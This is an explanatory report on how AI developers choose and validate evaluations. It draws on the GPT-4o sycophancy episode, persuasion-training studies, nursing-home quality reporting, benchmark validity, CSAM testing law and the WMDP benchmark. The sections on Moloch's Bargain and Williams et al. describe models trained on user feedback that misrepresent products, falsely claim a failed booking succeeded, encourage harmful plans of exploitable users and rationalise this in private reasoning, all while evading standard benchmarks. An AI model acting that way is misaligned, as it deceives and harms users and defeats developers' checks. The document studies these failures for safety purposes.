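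Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, including those of behaviour, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the new version of GPT-4o. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly cover it, and no evaluation in the release process tracked it. The company was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI weighed a few testers' unease against the good results and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

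The A/B tests were a poor check on this change. They compared versions partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used, so a model that had learned to flatter users for thumbs-up would do well in them. A list of channels would have shown user ratings twice, once as a training signal and once as a test measure. The safety evaluations were no better suited to detecting the problem, because those that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas a sycophantic model harms users who have no bad intent.

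OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, personality or other behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence comes from proxy measurements or testers' impressions and A/B results look good. It said it would let volunteers test updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its automated evaluations and A/B tests, and publish known limitations with each update. Its first statement had said it would revise how it uses feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

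This is OpenAI's own account, written within days of the event, and it contains no figures. The company did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't say how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. But the account shows that a developer with many evaluations, staff who knew about the risk and testers who sensed a problem can still release a model that has changed a lot on a property the developer doesn't track. Users noticed the sycophancy within a weekend because they could see it in the replies, whereas students' dependence on a maths tutor would stay hidden until at least the next exam.

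### Experiments with competition for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) deliberately trained models to win over an audience, as OpenAI had done by accident. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in three settings: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from political candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Each setting had 1,024 training items and 1,024 separate test items.

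For each item, the model wrote two messages, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different biographies, chose between them. One training method fine-tuned the model on the message the majority preferred. This is best-of-*n* selection with *n* = 2, so a model that imitated the preferred messages perfectly would have a KL divergence of at most 0.19 nats from the original model. The other method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the 20 simulated people thought of the two messages.

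El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for harmful content that no part of the training had mentioned. The table gives their results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the original, minus 50 percentage points.

| Setting | Harm | Model | Gain | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | Qwen | +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
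| Sales | Misrepresenting the product | Llama | +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | Qwen | +3.0 | 26.69% | 29.87% |
| Elections | Populist rhetoric | Llama | +4.9 | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Elections | Disinformation | Qwen | +3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Disinformation | Llama | +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.60% | 1.86% |
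| Social media | Encouraging unsafe behaviour | Llama | +2.4 | 0.98% | 1.37% |
| Social media | Disinformation | Qwen | +7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Disinformation | Llama | +2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Harm rose in nine of the ten cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example from the paper, a trained model described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description had not mentioned it.

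The increases are smaller in absolute terms than the percentages in the paper's abstract suggest, because those percentages are relative to small starting figures. The best known, a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media, is a change from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or about 32 more in 1,024. Misrepresentation by Qwen rose by about four pitches in 1,024. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs a gain from one model or training method with a harm from another, so the table is a better guide to how each model's gains compare with its harms.

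In the sales task, Qwen's win rate rose by only 0.08 points under the simpler method, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. The audience hardly preferred the new pitches, so it isn't clear that its preferences caused the increase. Fine-tuning a model on its own output may have side effects, and El and Zou's main comparison, which is with the untrained model, can't separate these from the effect of the audience's preferences. Training another copy on a randomly chosen message from each pair would have helped, and developers who want to be sure of a cause should include a control of this kind. The best-of-*n* probe already includes one, because the replies at *n* = 1 come from the same model with no selection.

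The only decrease was in Llama's tendency to produce disinformation on social media. Qwen, trained in the same way for the same audience, became much more prone to it, so a developer couldn't have worked out the direction of the change from the reward alone.

All the audiences used to train the models were simulated. El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches from the original Llama and from the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is unlikely to be chance. This supports the claim that training on simulated customers makes a model more persuasive to real ones. It does not test whether training on real customers would produce the same harms, since real customers might return the watch case.

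### When only a few users are affected

An older experiment shows how an average can completely hide an effect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down from simulated users over several rounds. The model had already had safety training, and at the start it behaved well in nearly all cases. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and agreeing with extreme political views. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error got bad feedback, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the trip was a good idea.

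Williams and colleagues then made only some users exploitable, meaning that those users would reward a harmful reply. In a therapy-like setting, the exploitable users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

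Standard tests missed this, as training on exploitable feedback often left scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity unchanged. When 2% of users were exploitable, the scores were no different from the original model's. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the trained model from lying, but the model began talking users out of the trip instead, which is harder to detect.

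The tutor's makers could easily make the same mistake. If 2% of pupils give five stars only for full solutions, a probe on 50 randomly chosen pupils has a 36% chance of including none of them. And if the tutor learns to give full solutions to those pupils alone, the overall share rises by at most two percentage points, which is too small for the 200-question probe to distinguish from noise. The makers can avoid this by drawing the questions from real training conversations and reporting the results separately for groups that might reward something different, such as pupils who mention a deadline or say that they are bad at maths. Williams and colleagues found that a judge model reading conversations like those in training could recognise the more blatant harms but often missed the subtler ones.

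Asking the trained model to explain itself is not much use. When the researchers let their models reason in private before answering, the reasoning almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

The models were small, and the simulated users were unrealistic in some respects, as the researchers acknowledge. In one setting, users who took up a harmful habit then enjoyed themselves and rated the chatbot highly. The result about the 2% depends less on realism than the others do, because it assumes only that a small minority of real people will reward replies that are bad for them. The GPT-4o episode six months later made that assumption easier to believe.

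### What nursing homes did with unreported care

Evidence on real organisations comes from outside AI. In 2002 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the US agency that runs public health insurance for older people, began publishing comparable quality scores for nursing homes, first in six pilot states and then nationwide. The scores covered selected aspects of care, using measures such as the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. Inspectors still checked about 190 aspects, most of which had no such score. A home that wanted to look good therefore had a reason to shift effort towards the aspects with published scores, as the teacher does in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

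In *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, Lu (2012) found that after publication began, nursing homes' scores improved on the reported aspects of quality and got worse on the unreported ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they put into quality, which suggests that they moved effort from one kind of care to another. In *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, Lu reports the same pattern in nonprofit homes, which responded as strongly as for-profit ones. A developer's good intentions may likewise do less than one would hope to protect the properties it leaves unmeasured.

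Werner, Konetzka and Kruse (2009) studied the same policy and found more encouraging results. Unreported care mostly did not get worse, and it improved in many homes. But in homes with low scores on the reported measures, it improved much less or declined.

The studies may differ partly because they used different evidence. Lu's paper on nonprofits counts the citations that inspectors issue when some aspect of care falls below a minimum standard. According to *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, a more recent working paper, nursing homes respond strongly to inspections, but nearly all of the response disappears as soon as the inspection ends. After 2002, homes may have done less to prepare the unreported aspects of care for inspection, which would produce more citations even if residents' daily care stayed the same. Citations also don't reflect changes in care that stays above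 the minimum.

The period a study covers may also matter. The nonprofit paper covers 5,434 homes inspected between January and September 2002, when some states had the policy and others did not yet. This difference between states makes it easier to attribute a change to the policy, but the data cover only the first months, when the quickest response is to move existing staff around. Over a longer period, homes have time to hire, retrain and reorganise, which could improve every kind of care. *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care* (Werner, Konetzka and colleagues, 2009), for example, used records from 1999 to 2005 to look at reported and unreported care for patients recovering after a hospital stay. But over several years, care may also improve for reasons unrelated to publication.

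The kind of care probably matters too. A home that assigns more nurses to reducing residents' pain may also notice other problems sooner, and so improve both kinds of care. Keeping better administrative records competes with both for nurses' time. A study will therefore find improvement if its unreported measures mostly cover care that improves alongside the reported care, and decline if more of them cover work that competes with it. The poor results of low-scoring homes fit this explanation, because a home with bad published scores and few spare staff has the most to gain from moving effort to the published measures but little spare effort to move.

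Even a decline in unreported care doesn't prove that residents were worse off. Lu points out that if the published aspects matter most to residents' health, concentrating on them may be a sensible use of limited staff. Lu (2023) later warned a US Senate committee, in *Written Testimony of Susan Feng Lu*, that providers may also improve their published scores by choosing easier patients. The tutor's average rating could rise in the same way if the company sold it mainly to schools with strong pupils, and the makers should rule that out before concluding that training has changed anything.

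Researchers could study what happened to unreported care only because someone had kept recording it. Checking the tutor in the same way means keeping its old versions and a fixed set of pupils' questions from the start, and looking first at the schools where it is rated lowest.

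## When a measurement would be invalid or would change no decision

Even after finding that star ratings favour full solutions, the tutor's makers may have good reason not to measure dependence. There may be no available test that measures it properly, or they might do the same thing whatever the result. They can check a test's validity by comparing its results with other evidence, and use a few lines of arithmetic to check whether those results could change their decision.

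### What makes a test valid

Suppose someone at the company proposes a cheap test of dependence, a questionnaire that asks pupils whether they could manage without the tutor. The test's construct validity is how well the answers support a claim about dependence. Psychologists developed the concept of construct validity for traits that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and they look for several kinds of evidence for it.

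| Kind of validity | What it requires | For the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The test covers the whole property | It should ask about every topic in the course, not just algebra |
| Predictive | Scores forecast what happens outside the test | Pupils who report more dependence should do worse than expected in unaided exams |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same property | A short unaided quiz should pick out much the same pupils |
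| Discriminant | Scores differ from tests of other properties | If the answers merely track confidence, the questionnaire measures confidence |

Agreement between markers doesn't show that a measurement is valid because, as Caban points out, markers can agree perfectly about a distorted signal. This could easily happen if the company tested the tutor on simulated pupils, since two markers might give identical scores to conversations that no real pupil would have. Caban also argues, as a rule of thumb, that losses of validity multiply. If a test keeps 70% of the valid signal when someone writes the tasks, 80% of that when software simulates the users, and 75% of the remainder when a model marks the results, 42% is left.

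### How often benchmark builders check

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), an Oxford-led review, examined how well the builders of language-model benchmarks deal with these questions. The reviewers began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. They narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 with a language model. A team of 29 experts read the remaining papers and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each benchmark, they recorded the phenomenon it was meant to measure, the task, the scoring metric and its builders' claims.

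| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that defined what they measured | 78.2% |
| Definitions that were contested, among papers that gave one | 47.8% |
| Papers that gave any evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Papers that used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Benchmarks built on complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The first two rows imply that only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Contested definitions were common among alignment benchmarks, which often target notions such as "harmlessness".

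Even a good benchmark may measure something besides its target. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, to be a generally valid test of school maths. But solving the problems also requires reading comprehension, and models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the originals have leaked into training data. A high score is therefore stronger evidence of skill at these problems than of general logical reasoning.

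The review is limited because it leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, and most papers had only one main reviewer. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 out of 1. More importantly, a benchmark without a validity argument may still be valid. The review shows that builders often haven't made this argument, so a user can't assume that a published test is sound, but it doesn't show that sound tests are impossible.

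In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that a test measures the wrong thing. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, dropped eight benchmarks with unusable rankings, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If two benchmarks both measure bias, they should rank models in a similar order. But rankings by accuracy on BBQ, the social-bias benchmark, correlated more strongly with rankings from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23).

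In one question, for example, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The passage doesn't include that information, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and the accuracy score doesn't show which. Desai and colleagues report that this score is often the only measure of bias in recent commercial releases.

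They also found that benchmarks with the same safety label often rank models quite differently, though they warn against treating this as proof of poor construction, because a property such as bias may have several independent parts. Tests of refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones) did separate cleanly, as their designers intended, so it is possible to build valid tests of at least some safety properties. If a test turns out to be invalid, that is a good reason to drop it, but dropping the property as well requires showing that no better test is available.

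### Whether anyone can benchmark how ethical a system is

For one property, two researchers argue that no valid benchmark could ever exist. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, which a journal published in revised form in 2025, make the case about how ethical a system is. Their argument has five steps:

1. A benchmark needs a correct answer to each question, against which to score the system.
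2. Moral dilemmas can't supply one. In the trolley problem, a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Philosophers use such cases to expose conflicts between moral theories, so the cases have no right answer by design.
3. Surveys can't supply one either. The Moral Machine experiment, an online game, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The answers record what people say they want, and a car that matches them agrees with the public, which may be mistaken.
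4. A score could therefore show that a system is ethical only if moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion and people can know them. Philosophers dispute this. Some think moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others think they are all false.
5. Even if there are moral facts, no test can cover the unlimited range of situations that a system may meet, and an error in a rare one may do great harm.

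Steps 2 and 3 are persuasive, and they undermine any product's claim to be ethical because it scored well on dilemmas. Step 4 doesn't establish that a benchmark is impossible, because LaCroix and Luccioni take no position on whether moral facts exist and show only that benchmark builders aren't entitled to assume them. The claim of impossibility then rests on step 5, which applies to every benchmark. No set of maths problems covers all of mathematics, yet a score on several hundred of them is still evidence. LaCroix and Luccioni are right that errors matter more in ethics than in chess. That is a reason to claim less from a score, but it doesn't make the score uninformative.

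The best reply is to accept most of the argument and measure something narrower that people agree on. LaCroix and Luccioni come close to this. They consider the objection that a vision system can learn to recognise unicorns even though none exist, and answer that this works because people agree on what a unicorn looks like. They concede that a benchmark could likewise measure agreement with social conventions. The 2022 version also recommends claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C". A school could specify that the tutor must not give a full solution before a pupil has made an attempt, must correct a wrong answer even if the pupil insists, and must not mock anyone. Testers could then check the tutor's replies against these rules without settling whether moral facts exist. The company would have to name the rules and their authors, and it couldn't add up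 the results and call the total an ethics score.

The ETHICS dataset, an attempt at the broader kind of test, shows the difficulty. It has separate questions for several moral theories. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024) relabelled 100 random prompts from each of three theories. They disagreed with the dataset's labels on 19% of the utilitarian pairs, which ask which of two situations is more pleasant. They also found that a model could answer 18% of the prompts about deontology (the ethics of duties and rules) just by knowing what is physically impossible. Finally, they object that the deontology prompts test only whether a model can follow rules, which every one of these theories allows for. Better labels would fix some of the earlier problems, but not this one.

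Narrow measures have their own weakness, because researchers choose the convenient ones. In another paper titled *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles from 257 papers. About 90% of the measures concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and the rest covered seven other principles, including dignity and autonomy.

None of this justifies a company's preference not to measure whether pupils have become dependent on the tutor. That is a factual question, which the company can answer with an exam. People don't have to agree on how bad dependence is before measuring it.

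### When a valid result would alter nothing

A valid test can still waste money if its result would change no decision. Rismani and colleagues found that many of the measures they collected came with little guidance on what score should change a design or stop a release. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises builders to settle which decisions depend on an evaluation before they develop it. *From More to Better* (2026) observes that each added evaluation also makes the results harder to interpret as a whole. The same paper notes that an evaluation can be useful without deciding a launch, since it may show developers which weakness to repair.

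Decision theorists define a test's value of information as the amount by which it reduces the expected loss from a decision. If every possible result would lead to the same choice, the value is zero.

Suppose the tutor's makers think there is a 20% chance that a new version causes harmful dependence. Releasing a harmful version would cause a loss of 100, on a scale that includes the harm to pupils. The makers could prevent the problem entirely with a fix, such as withholding full solutions until a pupil has tried the question, but the fix would cause a loss of 10.

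Without a test, shipping the version as it stands has an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, and fixing it has a loss of 10, so the makers should fix it. They should do so whenever the chance of harm is above 10%, because the loss from fixing is a tenth of the loss from the harm.

Now suppose they can buy a test with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, which means it flags 80% of harmful versions and clears 80% of harmless ones. To see what the test is worth, imagine 100 such decisions, 20 of them about harmful versions.

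| | 80% test | 60% test |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful versions flagged | 16 | 12 |
| Harmful versions cleared | 4 | 8 |
| Harmless versions flagged | 16 | 32 |
| Harmless versions cleared | 64 | 48 |
| Chance of harm after a flag | 16/32 = 50% | 12/44 = 27% |
| Chance of harm after an all-clear | 4/68 = 6% | 8/56 = 14% |

With the 80% test, a flag leaves the chance of harm well above 10%, so the makers apply the fix. An all-clear brings it below 10%, so they ship. Over the 100 decisions, they lose 320 on 32 fixes and 400 on the four harmful versions they ship, for a total of 720, or 7.2 per decision. The test reduces the expected loss from 10 to 7.2, so it is worth 2.8 per decision. Even a perfect test would be worth only 8, because they would still have to fix the 20 harmful versions.

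The 60% test is worth nothing because the makers should apply the fix whatever the result. Even after an all-clear, the chance of harm is still 14%, which is high enough to justify the fix. If they trust the all-clear and ship, then over 100 decisions they apply 44 fixes (440) and ship eight harmful versions (800). They lose an average of 12.4 per decision, compared with 10 if they skip the test and fix every version. A test that is equally good at flagging and clearing would have to be more than about 69% accurate before an all-clear justified shipping without the fix.

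A term-long trial that cost more than 2.8 would therefore not be worth running even at 80% accuracy, and the makers could justifiably leave dependence unmeasured. But they must then apply the fix, because shipping the version untested and unfixed carries an expected loss of 20, twice the expected loss with the fix.

The weakest number in the calculation is the 20%, which is a guess. The table shows what each test is worth under other guesses.

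| Chance of harm before testing | Best choice without a test | Value of 80% test | Value of 60% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Ship | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | Ship | 1.7 | 0 |
| 10% | Either | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 20% | Fix | 2.8 | 0 |
| 40% | Fix | 0 | 0 |

A test is most useful to people who are undecided, and it has no value to anyone so sure that no result would change their decision. If half the company thinks the chance is 5% and the other half thinks it is 20%, they disagree about whether to ship, but the result of the 80% test could change either group's decision.

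The calculation also assumes that the makers can act on what they learn. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) follows a firm's evaluation programme that produced findings every fortnight for five months. The firm changed its live system three times in that period. The paper suggests that the firm had enough information but too little capacity to make repairs, although three changes could also reflect a policy of bundling repairs into a few releases. A company that is short of repair capacity might gain more by hiring an engineer than by adding a test.

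The calculation also depends on whose losses it includes. If harmful dependence costs the company only 8 in lost sales, a fix that costs 10 would not be worth it to the company, even if the harm were certain. No result would change the company's decision, but the harm to pupils would be as large as before, and schools might well stop using the tutor if they saw a result showing that harm. Before the makers exclude a property because measuring it would change no decision, they should consider the decisions of everyone who would see the measurement.

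### Whether a poor measure is better than none

The 60% test does no harm to makers who give it its proper weight, so the many people who would object that some information must be better than none are right in one sense. Whether the test helps those makers depends largely on what kind of error it has.

Repeating a measurement reduces random error. Suppose the makers run three tests that are each right 60% of the time and whose errors are independent. If all three give an all-clear, the chance of harm drops from 20% to about 7%, and the makers can ship. If the tests share a flaw, such as a questionnaire that measures confidence, the second and third all-clears add almost no evidence.

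A constant error matters less when the makers care about a trend. A quiz that overstates pupils' unaided skill by five marks every term gives the wrong level, but the error cancels when the makers compare one term with the next. This works only while the error stays the same, which it would not if the company began selling to stronger schools or trained the tutor on the quiz.

Crude measures can also detect large effects. Imagine an unaided quiz in a few classes, with a standard error of four marks on the difference between pupils who use the tutor and those who don't. A gap of 12 marks would be hard to attribute to chance. But a gap of zero would be compatible with a true loss of up to about eight marks, so the makers should report that range rather than write that they found no effect. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with any similar estimate of uncertainty.

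The value of such a quiz depends on what the makers would do without it. Suppose it flags 30% of harmful versions and only 2% of harmless ones, so an alarm is much stronger evidence than an all-clear. The quiz is worth about 2 to makers who put the chance of harm at 8% and would otherwise ship. It is worth nothing if they put the chance at 20% and would otherwise apply the fix, because they would still apply it after an all-clear. An informal warning can also be useful when makers would otherwise ship, as when testers felt that GPT-4o was slightly off before the April 2025 update.

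People take false comfort from a weak test when they treat a good result as strong evidence, or stop looking because of it. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) mathematically models a similar problem, in which people receive advice from an AI system and then choose how much further checking to do. In the model, advice can make their final decisions worse if it discourages checking but isn't accurate enough to replace it. Likewise, reassuring questionnaire results could lead the tutor's makers to cancel teacher interviews that would have been more informative. They should therefore keep their existing checks when they adopt a weak test.

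### "Not measurable" and "not yet funded"

Companies and researchers can abuse the claim that no valid test exists, because it suggests that the property can't be measured when there may just be no money to develop a test. Reiter describes this from experience in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters*. He works on patient-support AI systems and has repeatedly seen language models produce text that upsets patients, but he had been trying without success to get support for work on benchmarks of emotionally appropriate writing. A journalist suggested to him that people consider abilities without a standard benchmark less interesting and important, including the greater emotional sensitivity of OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Reiter calls this logic circular, because low interest keeps a benchmark from being developed, and the lack of a benchmark keeps interest low.

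The circle does more damage where measurability determines which risks get attention. This is partly the case under OpenAI's safety framework, which lists "measurable" among its criteria for tracking a risk. Over-reliance on AI is clearly at risk of being neglected. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that current evaluation methods largely miss it, along with other effects of how people use AI, because they focus on what models can do.

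To check a claim that a property can't be measured, ask what a valid test would look like. Nobody can say what would make an answer to "how ethical is the tutor?" correct, so more money wouldn't help. Dependence can be tested with the term-long trial that ends in an unaided exam. If the makers decide that the trial costs more than it is worth, they should give the price as their reason, so that a school, a charity or a university can offer to pay it.

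## When measuring would itself cause harm

A term-long trial of the maths tutor would cost money but hurt nobody. Other tests cause harm even when they are cheap and valid. The tester may have to commit a crime, write down dangerous instructions, collect sensitive facts about people, or give developers a new measure to optimize for. Any of these can justify leaving a property unmeasured, but a narrower test can often provide some of the information at much less risk.

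### Tests that are crimes

Suppose the tutor's makers add an image generator to draw diagrams. A generator that can draw people may also be able to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and the direct way to find out is to prompt it to make some. In the UK, a tester who succeeded would have created an illegal image. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that the ban on creating or possessing such images covers AI-generated ones.

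That is a very strong reason not to run the test, but criminals generate abuse material with AI anyway. According to the factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that searches for abuse images online, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage rise it gives implies that there were 13 the year before. Developers who can't test can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a repair has worked, as Hanson (2025) told a fellow peer in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter he wrote as a Home Office minister.

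On 12 November 2025 the government proposed letting "authorised testers", including technology companies and child safety charities, check models before release, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. The Crime and Policing Bill already contained a power to authorise tests for child sexual abuse material. The new version, which covers the whole of the UK, extended that power to extreme pornography, intimate images made or shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming.

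The Home Office explained the design in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025). The Secretary of State authorises each tester and can attach conditions, charge fees to recover costs, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. Regulations may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break a condition. The Home Office left the details to regulations because it expects the technology and the list of testers to change, and it wants to issue new authorisations quickly enough to avoid gaps in testing.

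The bill became law as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, according to the government's collection of documents on the Act. Sections 111 and 112, which contain the testing power, came into force on 29 June. But section 111 only allows the Secretary of State to create defences for testers through regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve in draft. The factsheet, published in May, still described the defence as a power for ministers to use. Anyone planning a test in the UK therefore needs to find regulations that cover the relevant offence and then get an authorisation. Without both, the test is as risky as it was before the Act.

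Critics of the plan mostly wanted it to go further. Rani Govender of the NSPCC, a children's charity, told the BBC that testing "cannot be optional" and that developers should have a legal duty to do it. Sections 111 and 112 permit testing but don't require it. At the bill's report stage in the House of Lords, Baroness Kidron and three other peers tabled an amendment. The amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), would make providers of online services assess the risk of people using their services to create such images. A provider that found a risk would have two working days to report it and 14 days to agree on steps to reduce it.

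A duty to assess risk seems better than a duty to test. If every provider had to run the test, many more people would produce illegal images, some of them at companies with poor security. A provider can assess risk without generating anything, by examining its training data and safeguards, and leave the direct test to a few authorised specialists. But the critics are right that a legal defence helps only companies that want to test. Similarly, *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, supports legal protection for testers in the United States but doubts that xAI is much interested in making its model safer.

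American testers have no equivalent defence. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that federal law and most states prohibit synthetic CSAM, and that no exemption lets even approved organisations test whether a system can produce it. Testers also can't be sure in advance what would count as an offence. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an actual, identifiable child. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act 2003, which bans synthetic images only if they are obscene. Courts judge obscenity partly by community standards, and testers don't know what image a generator will produce until they run it. Federal law is looser on intimate images of adults, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act 2025 makes it a crime to distribute them but not to create or possess them.

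In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Mithani (2025) sets out the options for changing this. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law, but the exemption doesn't protect testers from federal prosecution. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, would prefer Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour that protects good-faith testers from prosecution. The Department of Justice could also publicly promise not to prosecute them, as it did for security researchers in 2022, though a later administration could withdraw the promise. People who want to produce abuse images might pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's own employees and contractors.

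OpenAI's *Protecting Children in the Age of Generative AI* (2026) likewise calls for a safe harbour from the states and clear protection for image testing from the federal government. It also recommends that states make clear that deliberately prompting a system for CSAM is a crime even if the system refuses. A state that adopted this rule without the safe harbour might leave testers worse off, since they could be prosecuted even when the model refused.

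The narrower measure is to test separately for the abilities that the harmful output combines. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child protection technology, suggests treating a model as capable of producing sexual images of children if it can produce both images of children and images of nude adults. Neither test requires an illegal image. A model that seems unable to produce one of the two may still be capable of it. Mithani reports preliminary results from a team that filtered out about 94% of the training images for a concept such as children and could still get the model to draw a child wearing glasses. The tests also don't measure whether the safeguards would block a real request.

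The tutor's makers could restrict its image tool to graphs and geometric figures, which would make the missing test much less important. A company that needs a general image generator should assume the model has the capability and build its safeguards accordingly. If it wants more evidence, it can work through an organisation with legal authority to handle the material. Thorn does this, but its engineers have to wait for partners to report back, which slows each round of improvement.

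### Tests that contain dangerous information

A thorough test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would consist of hard questions about making one, with answers that experts had checked. Publishing the test would give those questions and answers to people who want to make such a weapon. Publishing only the scores still carries some risk, because they show those people which model to ask. But a developer that runs no test has to guess whether a model is safe to release.

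Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to make a test that was safe to publish in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). The test has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Experts wrote questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as background a misuser would need to learn first. They then removed questions they judged too sensitive and checked the rest against export controls, the laws that restrict sending sensitive technical information abroad.

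The method assumes that people who know the dangerous material nearly always know the neighbouring material too. If so, a model that does badly on the neighbouring questions probably lacks the dangerous knowledge. A high score is harder to interpret. Someone who can answer questions about circuits may still be unable to rewire a house, and WMDP's questions don't test whether a model can guide a person through practical difficulties. WMDP is therefore better for ruling out a danger than for establishing one, and it has become less useful for ruling one out as models have learned more science.

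Publishing WMDP also gave developers a score they could train models to lower. Its makers released it with an unlearning method, which alters a trained model to remove particular knowledge. The method reduced WMDP scores nearly to the level of guessing while leaving general ability mostly intact. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki et al., 2024) then showed that fine-tuning such a model on just ten unrelated examples could bring back most of the knowledge. The low scores had accurately reflected what the model would answer but understated what someone could get out of it with a little effort.

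Later tests cover material closer to the dangerous knowledge, and their makers restrict who can see the questions, the second of the four forms of exclusion. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Its makers kept the full set off the public internet and share it selectively, but they published their method and results. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, which might look mediocre without the experts' average for comparison.

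When access is restricted, outsiders can't check whether the questions measure what the builder claims. Bean and colleagues found that builders of public benchmarks often give no evidence of construct validity, and there is no reason to assume that builders of private ones do better. A few independent reviewers could read the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish an opinion on their quality. The builder can publish the human baseline, the scoring rule, the uncertainty and some harmless examples without helping a would-be misuser. Even this much openness is harder for tests of nuclear knowledge, because much of the subject is classified.

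### Tests that need sensitive personal data

The tutor might teach some groups of pupils worse than others, for example by misreading questions from children whose first language isn't English. Nobody can check whether pupils of different ethnicities, religions or health conditions learn equally well from it without knowing which pupils belong to which group. The company holds no such data, and many parents would prefer that it not collect any.

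In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) examined this problem by interviewing 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it. Nearly all methods for detecting bias require demographic data or a proxy for it, and the practitioners often had neither. Some could see no personal data at all, while others were legally required to collect demographic data and check for discrimination. The line between these cases can be arbitrary. American mortgage lenders, for example, have to record applicants' race, but lenders offering other consumer credit generally may not ask about it.

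Without the data, a company can't show whether its system discriminates. Any discrimination may well continue, because a model that never receives a pupil's ethnicity can still respond to names, dialect or the school's location, all of which carry some of the same information.

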